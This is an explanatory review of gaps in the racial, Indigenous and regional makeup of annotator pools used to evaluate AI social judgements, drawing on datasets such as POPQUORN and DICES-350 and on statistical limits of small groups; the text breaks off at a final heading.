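# Representation gaps in annotator pools: regional, Indigenous and racial coverage in datasets used to evaluate AI on social judgements

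## Annotators, social judgements and evaluation by demographic group

Many AI systems have to make social judgements, such as whether a comment is offensive, how polite an email is, or whether a chatbot's reply is safe. These questions have no single correct answer, and people's answers depend on norms that vary with age, place and upbringing. To evaluate a system's social judgements, researchers compare them with ratings from people, called annotators or raters. The people who rated the items in a dataset are its annotator pool.

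Some of these comparisons test whether a model agrees with a single group, such as Black Americans or the residents of one country. Researchers can make such a comparison only if enough members of the group rated the material. For many racial, Indigenous and regional groups, few or no members did, or the dataset's makers did not record who the raters were.

### How a rating dataset is made

Pei and Jurgens followed the usual steps to build POPQUORN, the dataset they describe in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*. For its offensiveness ratings, they began with 6,000 Reddit comments from an earlier dataset, removed the very short and very long ones, and picked 1,500 of the rest. They favoured comments near the middle of the offensiveness scale because they guessed that a rater's background matters most in borderline cases. Each rater saw 50 comments and rated, from 1 to 5, how offensive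 they would find each one if they read it on Reddit.

The raters came from Prolific, an online platform where people take part in paid studies (other dataset makers hire a vendor with its own workforce). The 262 raters gave 13,036 ratings, an average of 8.7 per comment. Afterwards they were asked about their gender, age, race and education, with the option to decline, and more than 95% filled in the form.

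The instructions given to raters determine what a rating means. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) points out that a dataset maker may want raters to apply a platform's written policy and set aside their own experience. In that case, a rater who departs from the policy has made a mistake. If raters are asked for their own reactions, as in POPQUORN, two people can disagree without either being wrong.

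The annotators disagreed a good deal about what was offensive. Their ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of this surely comes from haste or inattention, which alpha cannot separate from real differences of view. But controlled comparisons of raters have found that part of the disagreement follows group lines.

### Merged labels

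Dataset makers have usually merged the ratings for each item into one label, by majority vote or averaging. This works well for questions such as whether a photograph contains a face, where most raters are right and stray errors cancel out. On social judgements, merging can remove a minority's view, so Denton and colleagues recommend that dataset makers also consider releasing the individual responses. These annotator-level labels keep each person's rating separate, under an anonymous identifier. If the identifier also links to the person's demographic answers, other researchers can regroup the ratings later.

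Take an invented comment that twelve people rate on a three-point scale. Eight of them belong to group A and four to group B.

| | Not offensive | Somewhat offensive | Very offensive | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (8 raters) | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Group B (4 raters) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| All 12 raters | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Model's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | |

Seven of the twelve annotators chose "not offensive", so a majority vote gives the comment that label, although nobody in group B chose it. The model's most likely answer is also "not offensive", so a test against the majority label marks it as correct.

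The scores in the last column come from comparing the model with a reference distribution, meaning the spread of ratings that a group gave to the item. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, use the earth mover's distance for this. It measures how much probability one would have to shift, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale with K points:

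EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P₍K−1₎ − Q₍K−1₎|

score = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

P₁, P₂ and so on are the model's running totals up to each point of the scale, and the Qs are the group's. At the first point, the model's total is 0.75 and group B's is 0. At the second, the totals are 1 and 0.25. Each gap is 0.75, so the distance is 1.5 out of a possible 2, and the score is 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.94 for group A. The pooled score of 0.79 looks fairly good largely because group A supplied two thirds of the ratings.

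Averages can also hide differences between groups. In an example Occhipinti and colleagues take from POPQUORN, four men and four women rated a comment attacking politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Both groups averaged 2.5 on the five-point scale, but the men all chose 2 or 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5.

### Two evaluation designs

Demographic-conditioned evaluation scores a model against the ratings of one demographic group at a time, as in the last column of the table. The model does not need any information about the group, because only the ratings used to score it change. In demographic prompting, a researcher changes the model's input by telling it to answer as a person with a stated race, age, gender or other attribute. This method is appealing partly because the model's answers might substitute for those of raters who were never recruited.

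The names are easy to confuse, especially because Occhipinti and colleagues call the prompting "demographic conditioning". Their study combines the two designs. They score a model's answer without a profile against a group's ratings, then add a profile of that group to the prompt and score the new answer against the same ratings. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the profile.

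On the comment about women's bodies, their formula gives Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, a score of 0.76 against the men's ratings and 0.64 against the women's when the prompt contains no profile. With the matching profile, the scores rise to 0.91 and 0.67. When told to answer as a woman, the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which only two of the four women had chosen. Eight raters and one comment are far too few to judge the model, but they illustrate what each design measures.

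Both designs need the same human data. A researcher can ask a model to answer as a Navajo grandmother and get a full set of probabilities, but cannot check whether they are accurate if no Navajo grandmother rated the item.

This gets worse as a profile combines more attributes. A cell is the set of annotators who share an attribute or a combination of attributes, such as Black women. Cells shrink quickly as attributes are added, so Occhipinti and colleagues stopped at two.

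### Four kinds of coverage gap

A dataset has a coverage gap where it cannot supply a usable reference distribution for a group. This can happen in four ways:

- The group is absent. Prolific offers representative samples only for residents of the UK and the US, so a pool built from one has no raters living in India or Nigeria.
- The group is too small to analyse. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a comparison of language models with human raters in content moderation, covers only the ten larger demographic groups in its data.
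- The dataset merges the group into another category. Datasets that follow the 1997 US standard count people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White, and there were between 3.1 and 5.2 million of them in 2024, by the estimates that Meguerditchian (2026) gives in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*
- Nobody recorded the group. Pei and Jurgens cite a 2020 review of 63 datasets of offensive language, of which only 12 reported detailed information about their annotators.

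A table of results has no row for a group that is absent, very small, merged with another or unrecorded. Recruiting more people can fix the gap if the group is absent or very small. A merged group can be separated again if the raters' original answers survive, but an unrecorded group usually can't be recovered.

Gaps can also appear when researchers reuse a dataset. Pei and Jurgens had enough Hispanic raters to include them in their analysis of offensiveness. Occhipinti and colleagues used the same ratings but kept only Asian, Black and White raters because they needed a stable distribution for each group.

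### Where the racial categories come from

Many pools use the race categories of the US census to classify raters. These categories follow Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, a federal standard maintained by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces the standard's three versions. The 1977 version had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and treated Hispanic origin separately, as an ethnicity. In 1997 the office split Asians and Pacific Islanders into separate categories and made self-identification the preferred method.

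*The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, from the Office of Management and Budget, combines race and ethnicity into one question with seven minimum categories: the five races of the 1997 version, Hispanic or Latino (previously an ethnicity), and Middle Eastern or North African (previously part of White). The Office describes the categories as socio-political constructs and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically.

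The way a form asks about race affects how many people are counted in each category. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of that rise to better question design, coding and processing. Dataset makers make similar choices, often with less thought, when they write demographic forms for annotators.

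The 2024 categories may not last. Federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt them, but the form for the 2026 census test left them out, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The Census Bureau has also dropped them from the 2027 American Community Survey, its large yearly survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. In September 2026 it proposed removing questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census entirely. Contreras notes that the bureau could still ask about them on other surveys and draw on government records. Recruitment platforms set their racial quotas from census figures, so a change in the census would eventually affect annotator pools.

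### What a "representative sample" matches

Pei and Jurgens describe their pool as representative of the US population in sex, age and race. They bought the sample from Prolific, which defines "representative" narrowly. Prolific divides its standard sample into 50 subgroups, using five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups. It gives each subgroup one place and allocates the rest in proportion to the population. If places are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher can remove the age limits on those places, so a younger Asian woman may take a place meant for an older one.

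The five ethnic groups are White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other. Prolific takes them from the UK's Office for National Statistics and lists no separate set for US samples. The lack of Hispanic and Native American groups seems to conflict with a footnote in which Pei and Jurgens say that the categories rest on US census questions. Prolific may have changed its method since they collected their data in or before 2023. The discrepancy may also arise because they asked raters about their background again in their own survey, which would explain why their analysis has a Hispanic category. If so, no quota governed how many Hispanic raters joined. Companies also define a representative sample differently. The census-matched quotas in CloudResearch's *How to Gather Demographically-Representative Samples in Online Studies* include Hispanic or Latino origin.

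A sample can also match the census on its quotas but differ from the population in other ways. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares a Prolific sample from 2024 with a nationally representative one. The Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex and roughly so on race and region, but its members were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. Education and politics could plausibly affect what a person finds offensive or polite.

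Even an annotator pool that perfectly matched the population would work badly for comparing groups, though it would suit estimating the average American's rating. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, make a similar point about test material, using the example of a system for detecting hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of posts would be overwhelmingly Brazilian and would provide little evidence about Portugal, where the word "bicha", a slur in Brazil, means a queue. They argue that the amount of material needed for a community does not have to be proportional to its population.

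The same reasoning applies to raters. A group that makes up 1% of the population has about three members in a sample of 300. If each of them rates 50 comments out of 1,500, as in POPQUORN, the three cover at most 150 comments, leaving at least 1,350 with no rating from that group.

### Indigenous identity

Indigenous identity fits these schemes poorly because countries define it differently. Australian government bodies commonly look for descent, self-identification and acceptance by the community. Canada's constitution lists three Aboriginal peoples, and a separate federal register records who holds legal status as a First Nations person. A single "Indigenous" box on an international rater survey would group together people who meet different definitions.

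In the United States it is also a political status. Tribal Nations are governments with their own citizens, and the federal government has trust and treaty responsibilities towards them. Fosha (2026), in *What Proposed 2030 Census Changes Could Mean for Native Communities*, written for the Native American Rights Fund, opposes the 2030 proposal partly on those grounds, arguing that without the question, tribes would have less control over how others understand their communities. Sobotta (2026) reports in *Tribal Leaders Push Back on Proposed Census Changes* that more than 500 tribal leaders attended an online consultation on the plan.

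A race checkbox does not capture that status. The Office of Management and Budget bars agencies from using its categories to decide who is eligible for a federal programme, and a person can tick "American Indian or Alaska Native" without being a citizen of any tribe. More detailed checkboxes may not solve the problem. The U.S. Census Bureau (2024), in *What Updates to OMB's Race/Ethnicity Standards Mean for the Census Bureau*, found that they gave equal or better detail for every major group except American Indian or Alaska Native respondents. Anyone assembling a pool of Native raters therefore has to decide whether the test concerns everyone who identifies as Native or the citizens of a particular nation, whose norms of politeness and offence may differ from those of a neighbouring nation.

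## Experiments on whether groups rate the same material differently

A gap in an annotator pool distorts results only if the missing people would have rated the material differently from those who took part. To test this, researchers have given the same comments, emails or chatbot conversations to several groups and compared their ratings. They have often found differences between group averages, but most are small, and people within each group disagree a great deal.

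### Average ratings in POPQUORN

POPQUORN contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people in the United States. Across its four tasks, 262 people rated Reddit comments for offensiveness, 506 rated how polite an email would seem if a colleague had sent it, 257 rewrote emails to sound more polite, and 459 answered questions about short passages. The 3,718 emails rated for politeness include the rewritten ones.

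Pei and Jurgens compared the groups with a mixed-effects regression in which every comment or email has its own baseline and each of the rater's attributes (gender, age, race and education) adds a fixed amount. Raters saw different sets of 50 items, so without the baselines, a group that happened to get nastier comments would look more easily offended. The coefficient for a racial group is the estimated gap, in points on the five-point scale, between its members and Asian raters of the same gender, age bracket and education who rate the same item.

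| Compared with Asian raters | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.184 (0.045) | +0.192 (0.032) |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.405 (0.078) | +0.057 (0.036) |
| White | −0.104 (0.038) | +0.060 (0.027) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. Asian raters are the reference group, so the gap between any two other groups is found by subtracting one group's figure from the other's. Black raters scored the same comment about 0.29 points higher than White raters did and 0.59 points higher than Hispanic raters did. A gap of 0.29 is equivalent to raising 29 of every 100 ratings by one point.

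Differences between racial groups varied by task. Hispanic and Asian raters differed substantially on offensiveness but not on politeness. Black raters found the comments more offensive and the emails more polite, so they were not consistently harsher or more lenient across the two tasks. Ratings also varied with age and education. Raters aged 60 to 64 scored comments 0.309 points higher for offensiveness than those aged 18 to 25, and people with a college degree rated emails 0.145 points less polite than those who had finished only high school.

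The standard errors are probably too small, because the regression has a baseline for each item but none for each rater. Some people give high ratings more readily than others, and the regression treats 50 ratings from one such person as 50 independent pieces of evidence. If lasting differences between raters made up, say, a tenth of the unexplained variation in the regression, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large. The gap between Black and Asian raters on offensiveness would then no longer be statistically significant, while the Hispanic gap on offensiveness and the Black gap on politeness would narrowly remain so.

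A race coefficient can also reflect factors other than social norms. In the question-answering task, where most answers are plainly right or wrong, Asian raters scored higher than the other three groups, by 0.06 to 0.15 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. Pei and Jurgens link this to unequal education and economic opportunity in the United States. Some of the gaps in offensiveness and politeness ratings might likewise come from familiarity with the material or how much time raters had for the work.

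### Every rater, every conversation

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe DICES-350, a dataset in which every rater judged the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The team recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each of the twelve combinations of three age groups and four racial groups. For each conversation, raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on topics such as harm, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe".

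Because every rater rated the same 350 conversations, a researcher can compare two groups' shares of "unsafe" ratings on any conversation without adjusting for who saw what. Agreement between any two raters can also be measured with some precision, whereas two POPQUORN raters may share only a handful of comments. Every conversation has ratings from every group in the pool. However, the number of raters is still small. The 36,400 overall ratings that remain after quality checks come from 104 raters, with between 13 and 25 in each racial group.

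Those checks removed 19 people. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, list the warning signs as working unusually fast or slowly, giving the same answer repeatedly, and disagreeing with other raters unusually often. Researchers then inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand. Disagreement is an awkward criterion for a dataset meant to capture differences of view, because someone with a rare but sincere opinion will also disagree unusually often. The checks removed six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters (the dataset's term for Latino and Latina people). That difference may be chance, but comparisons of agreement between groups use only the remaining raters.

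In an example from Homan and colleagues, a person tells a chatbot that they are going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they get back. About 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. With groups of 23 and 25 people, chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly one comparison in fifty, so a dataset of 350 conversations could contain several such gaps even if the groups did not really differ. The history of lynching makes a real difference more plausible here than the numbers alone would.

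### Agreement within groups

If a group shares a view of what is unsafe, its members should agree with each other more than with outsiders. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of agreement in DICES-350. They used Krippendorff's alpha for agreement within a group, and a similar measure that pairs each member with people outside the group for agreement with outsiders. They then divided the first by the second, so a ratio above 1 suggests a shared view that sets the group apart.

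| Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 |
| Black | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| Latine | 0.215† | 0.189† | 1.14† |
| Multiracial | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.92 |
| White | 0.145 | 0.159† | 0.91 |
| Asian women | 0.073† | 0.134† | 0.54† |
| Black women | 0.213† | 0.188 | 1.13† |
| Latine women | 0.238† | 0.199‡ | 1.20† |
| White men | 0.218† | 0.173 | 1.26‡ |
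| White women | 0.114† | 0.152† | 0.75† |

To test these figures, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and counted how often a random group produced a value as extreme as the real one. This treats the rater as the unit of evidence, which the POPQUORN regression does not. A dagger (†) marks values that fewer than 5% of the shuffles matched. Dozens of such tests will produce some daggers by chance, and only two values, marked ‡, survived a correction for the number of tests. These are Latine women's agreement with outsiders and the ratio for White men. The other marked values are tentative but worth testing with more raters.

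Latine women, the most cohesive group in the table, have an alpha of only 0.238. White raters as a whole look unremarkable because the group combines White men with White women, who agreed with each other far less. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one.

How racial groups rank on internal agreement depends on the measure. By alpha, White raters are tied for the lowest agreement. When Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of each group that picked its most popular answer, White raters agreed significantly more than the other groups. The two results are compatible because raters who mostly answer "safe" will often agree, and alpha discounts the agreement expected from that habit alone.

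A group whose members agree closely with one another can still have the same average rating as everyone else. Homan and colleagues studied rating levels using DICES-350 and a larger companion set, with 252 raters in total across the United States and India. Their regression included a baseline for each rater and each conversation. They found no clear effect of race alone for any of the main groups, but stronger effects of race combined with gender. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to give a rating other than "safe".

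Race alone had weak effects, except in a leftover category of seven people, in which Homan and colleagues had merged four Middle Eastern or North African raters with three others to protect their anonymity. They estimated that raters in this category were 2.6 times as likely as White raters to give an answer other than "safe". Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the merger makes it impossible to tell which raters' views the estimate reflects.

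### Comments about the raters' own groups

Differences might be larger when the material concerns the raters themselves. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* with three pools of raters aged 18 to 35 in the United States: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. They collected five ratings from each pool for each of 25,500 comments from news sites, or 382,500 ratings in total. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the researchers picked the rest to mention neither.

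The table gives each pool's odds of applying a label, divided by the control pool's odds. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

With so many ratings, even tiny differences are statistically significant, and most of these are tiny. The figure of 1.40 reflects a small absolute difference because threats are rare. If the control pool saw a threat in 1% of comments, the African American pool would see one in about 1.4%.

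The averages hide disagreements in opposite directions. On 12.4% of comments, the African American and control pools' average toxicity scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, and neither pool was consistently stricter. One commenter wrote sarcastically that people would call a man who had shot two police officers mentally ill, rather than a terrorist, because he was white. All five control raters called that comment toxic and none of the African American raters did. Another commenter pointedly remarked that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called that comment toxic and none of the control raters did. A model scored only on its average toxicity rating could get both comments wrong for African American readers and still appear to match their judgements.

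These two examples are extreme cases, taken from the comments with the widest gaps. The 12.4% also needs a baseline, because two sets of five raters from the same pool would also differ by a full point on some comments. However, the recruitment may have narrowed the real differences. A vendor admitted only people who got at least 75% of 50 practice questions right, and it favoured the highest scorers. The practice questions avoided ambiguous cases about the two groups, but raters still learned a common standard from them.

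### Identity and beliefs

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured people's beliefs as well as their race to look for explanations of such gaps. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts. Some posts were hostile to Black people, some were harmless posts in African American English (a set of dialects common among Black Americans), and some merely contained swearing. The participants also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for unrestricted offensive speech, and respect for tradition.

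Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and White participants rated them 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Ratings were much more strongly associated with racist beliefs, with a correlation of −0.51 between participants' scores for those beliefs and their offensiveness ratings. Racist beliefs were therefore associated with about 26% of the variation between participants (the square of the correlation). Race was associated with about 1%, partly because only 13% of the participants were Black.

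Sap and colleagues expected White participants to rate posts in African American English as more offensive than Black participants did, but they found no significant difference. Participants who scored higher for racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist (correlation 0.09).

A second study collected six ratings for each of 571 posts from a pool of 173 people, which is closer to how researchers build real datasets. This time the regression had a baseline for each rater. Raters with more racist beliefs still rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, and more conservative raters still rated posts in African American English as more offensive. Raters' race was not significantly associated with their ratings of either kind of post. Only about 35 of the 173 people were Black, though, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

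Some beliefs are more common in some racial groups than in others, so a gap between the groups' ratings may exist because of those beliefs. The result still points to a risk in recruiting by race alone. A pool can meet its quota of Black raters and still misrepresent Black Americans if the people who sign up are unusually liberal or young, and the 2024 Prolific sample did lean liberal. A rater's job can also matter. In DICES-350, the label from in-house safety experts differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of conversations, nearly always because the experts called a conversation unsafe and the majority did not.

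### How much demographics explain

Biester and colleagues (2022) found no significant differences between men and women on four annotation tasks, as Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues report in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). Pei and Jurgens also found none in ratings of offensiveness. Neither result concerns race, but both are reminders that demographic groups may not differ in their ratings.

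*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that raters' recorded characteristics explained little of the variation in ten sets of ratings. It divided the variation in each set into a part explained by the text, a part explained by the raters' characteristics, and a remainder. For offensiveness in POPQUORN, the text explained 29% and the characteristics 2.9%, which left 68% unexplained. Across nine of the ten sets, the share explained by characteristics ranged from 1.4%, for politeness, to 10.6%, for a set that included questions about attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. In the tenth, which volunteers in 87 countries had rated, it was 0.5%. By comparison, a regression with the same kinds of information explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

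These shares are too low for race, age and gender to be the main reason raters disagree, but they leave some room for group differences. Hu and Collier's regression added up the separate effects of each characteristic, so it would miss a pattern like the one in DICES-350, where race mattered mostly in combination with gender. Some of the remaining variation is carelessness, which data on raters' backgrounds could not explain.

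They also added a baseline for each rater, and the estimated effects of the characteristics hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring about the size of the POPQUORN coefficients, but it does not correct their standard errors.

### Why averages say little about individuals

A real difference between groups can coexist with a tiny share of explained variation. Suppose two groups make up shares p and 1 − p of a pool, their average ratings are a distance D apart, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of s. Then

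share explained = p(1 − p)D² / [p(1 − p)D² + s²]

In POPQUORN, the gap D between Black and White raters on offensiveness is 0.29. If we assume that s is 1 point and the groups are equally large, group membership explains 2% of the variation in ratings. A randomly chosen person from the higher-rating group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If 200 people from each group gave one rating each, the gap between the two averages would be almost three times its standard error. Those ratings would be good evidence that the groups differ, but knowing someone's group would be almost useless for predicting their rating.

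Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. Even if White raters on average find African American English more toxic than other raters do, a particular White rater may not.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group information helps to predict individuals' ratings. They took toxicity ratings from 5,002 people in the United States and trained a model with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and repeated this with people assigned to groups at random. The group layers did not significantly improve the predictions. For women, the accuracy scores were 62.2 without gender layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with random groups. However, the experiment left out race. The model had also already learned from about 20 ratings by each person, which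 left little for group information to add.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed both limitations in a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on five datasets, including DICES-350 and the offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN, and included race among the rater attributes. When the model predicted how raters from the training data would judge new texts, adding their attributes improved its predictions somewhat, but adding their anonymous identifiers improved them much more. Most of the improvement from attributes came from raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so their profile worked like an identifier. For raters who were not in the training data, adding attributes to the text barely improved predictions.

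This is the most direct evidence that race and other attributes predict individual ratings poorly, although it reuses old ratings and so does not test whether the group differences, or their absence, would recur with new people. It is weaker evidence about group averages, because the researchers scored the model on whether it chose the exact point on the scale, and a shift of 0.2 or 0.3 points in a group's average will seldom change which point is most likely. In DICES-350, the model also had to learn any racial pattern from fewer than 104 people.

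### What this means for a missing group

The effect of a missing group depends on how the ratings are used. If a group would make up 13% of a pool and rates comments 0.29 points higher than everyone else, leaving it out lowers the pool's average by about 0.04 points, which few users of the dataset would notice. In a demographic-conditioned evaluation, using other people's ratings in place of the group's own would introduce an error of the full 0.29 points. The error could be several times larger on comments like the two about race and crime in Goyal and colleagues' study.

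In the formula above, the share of variation a group explains shrinks with the group's size. A group that makes up 1% of a pool could differ from the rest by a full point, more than any racial gap in POPQUORN, and still explain only about 1% of the variation. A group missing from the pool explains none, however different its ratings would be, so low explained variation is not evidence that missing groups agree with everyone else.

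Group membership only weakly predicts how an individual will rate, so adding one or two members of a missing group does little to fill the gap. Their ratings will mostly reflect their own temperament, politics and attention that day. It takes many members for those individual differences to cancel out and leave an average that describes the group.

Researchers also cannot estimate a missing group's ratings by extrapolating from the groups they have measured, because the gaps between groups change size and even direction from task to task. In their analysis of offensiveness, Pei and Jurgens removed any category with too few people in it, which excluded 16 raters. POPQUORN therefore provides no estimate of how ratings from those categories differ.

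## Statistical limits of small and empty groups

Pei and Jurgens's POPQUORN dataset is useful for working out how many raters a group needs. A researcher needs dozens of a group's members to estimate its average across all the material, and hundreds to estimate its view of each comment.

### How many ratings a small group supplies

In POPQUORN's offensiveness task, 262 raters each saw 50 of 1,500 comments, and each comment received 8.7 ratings on average. Suppose that a group makes up 1.3% of the population and joins the pool in proportion. The pool would then contain about 3.4 of its members (262 × 0.013). Any one rater sees a given comment with a probability of one in thirty, so the share of comments with at least one rating from the group is

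1 − (29/30)^3.4 ≈ 0.11

The group would have no rating on the other 89% of comments, and two or more ratings on fewer than 1%. If a platform drew its raters at random, about 3% of pools this size would by chance contain nobody from the group, and another 11% would contain one person.

Larger groups can also have too few ratings per comment. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly trimmed version of the same data, in which White raters supplied 79% of 12,088 ratings, Black raters 13% and Asian raters 8%. Each comment therefore had an average of 6.4 ratings from White raters, 1.1 from Black raters and 0.6 from Asian raters. If raters received their comments at random, about a third of the comments had no rating from a Black rater and about half had none from an Asian rater. To get ten ratings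 from one group on every comment, a dataset maker would need 300 raters from that group, each rating 50 comments.

### The precision of a group's average

A group's average across all comments is an easier target, because every rating from the group contributes to it. Its precision depends on two kinds of variation. Some people consistently give higher ratings than others, and σ_r is the standard deviation of that general tendency. People also react to particular comments in their own ways, or click carelessly, and σ_e is the standard deviation of this leftover part. If n raters each rate m comments, and the analysis already allows for how offensive each comment is, then

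variance of the group's average = σ_r²/n + σ_e²/(nm)

The calculation assumes that σ_r is 0.5 points, σ_e is 0.9 points and m is 50. The split between σ_r and σ_e is a guess, but their combined standard deviation of 1.03 points is close to the roughly 1.1 points calculated from the standard errors in Pei and Jurgens's regression.

For three raters, the variance is 0.25/3 + 0.81/150, or 0.089, which gives a standard error of 0.30. The 95% interval is ±1.28 points. It extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average instead of the usual two, because three people give a very poor idea of how much raters differ. The largest racial gap in POPQUORN was 0.59 points, so this interval is too wide to show whether a group's views are unusual. For 23 raters, the number of Black raters left in DICES-350 after its quality checks, the interval is ±0.22 points.

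A researcher who wants to compare two groups needs still more people. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the 5% significance level. The number of raters needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_r² + σ_e²/m) / d²

By this calculation, reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 points requires about 105 raters per group. With 23 in each group, a study would reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 points or more. Even if the comparison group were so large that its average was known exactly, the small group would still need 53 members to detect a 0.2-point difference.

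A representative sample would need about 8,100 raters to include 105 members of a group that makes up 1.3% of the population, which makes it an expensive way to find them.

### More items cannot replace more raters

Adding raters shrinks both terms of the variance formula, while adding comments shrinks only the second. The table applies the same assumptions to several designs.

| Raters | Comments each | Total ratings | 95% interval |
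|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 150 | ±1.28 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 4,500 | ±1.24 |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | ±0.24 |
| 23 | 50 | 1,150 | ±0.22 |
| 105 | 50 | 5,250 | ±0.10 |

If three people from a group each rated all 1,500 comments, their ratings would show their own tendencies almost perfectly but very little else about the group. Thirty people rating five comments each would give a far better estimate of the group's tendencies with a thirtieth of the ratings. Dataset makers have a practical reason to collect more ratings from fewer people, because recruiting each new person from a small group takes time and money, while a willing rater can do another batch.

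How best to divide an annotation budget between items and ratings per item depends on the aim of the evaluation. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends more items over more ratings per item, because rankings of systems were more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. Ranking systems by their average quality mostly requires a wide range of documents, while checking whether a model reproduces the spread of human answers requires many answers to the same question. Comparing demographic groups also requires ratings from many different members of each group.

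### Standard errors that leave out the rater

Because the regression that Pei and Jurgens ran has no baseline, or random effect, for each rater, its published standard errors are too small by a factor of roughly

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_e²)

If lasting differences between raters make up a tenth of the unexplained variation (ρ = 0.1), the factor is 2.4, as given earlier. Under the assumptions used here, ρ is 0.24 and the factor is 3.5. None of the gaps between Asian raters and the other racial groups would then be statistically significant on either offensiveness or politeness.

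The published race coefficients are noisy partly because they use Asian raters as the reference group. Asian raters made up about 19 of the 243 people in Alipour and colleagues' version of the data, so noise in their average affects every coefficient. The gap of 0.29 points between Black and White raters on offensiveness is more reliable. With about 32 Black and 192 White raters, its standard error under these assumptions is 0.10, so the gap would remain significant.

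The Hispanic coefficient on offensiveness is the largest of the race coefficients and probably the least reliable. Its standard error is about twice as large as those for Black and White raters, which, given the sizes of the other groups, is consistent with a pool of only about five Hispanic raters. One or two unusually tolerant people could have produced most of the effect.

Other datasets show the same problem. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated two models from the DICES-350 ratings. One matched the human raters, and the other was the same but with 30% of its answers randomly altered. The paper then tested whether 5,000 ratings were enough to tell the models apart by accuracy. The p-value was 0.019 when new raters were drawn for each conversation, which ignores individual raters' habits, and 0.045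 when each rater's answers were kept together across conversations.

The effect was larger on a dataset of toxic comments that people had rated in batches of 20. When Pandita and colleagues kept each batch's raters together, the number of ratings needed to detect the difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. They left demographic groups to future work. Small groups are likely to fare worse, since each one's ratings come from only a few people.

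### Who annotated Ruddit?

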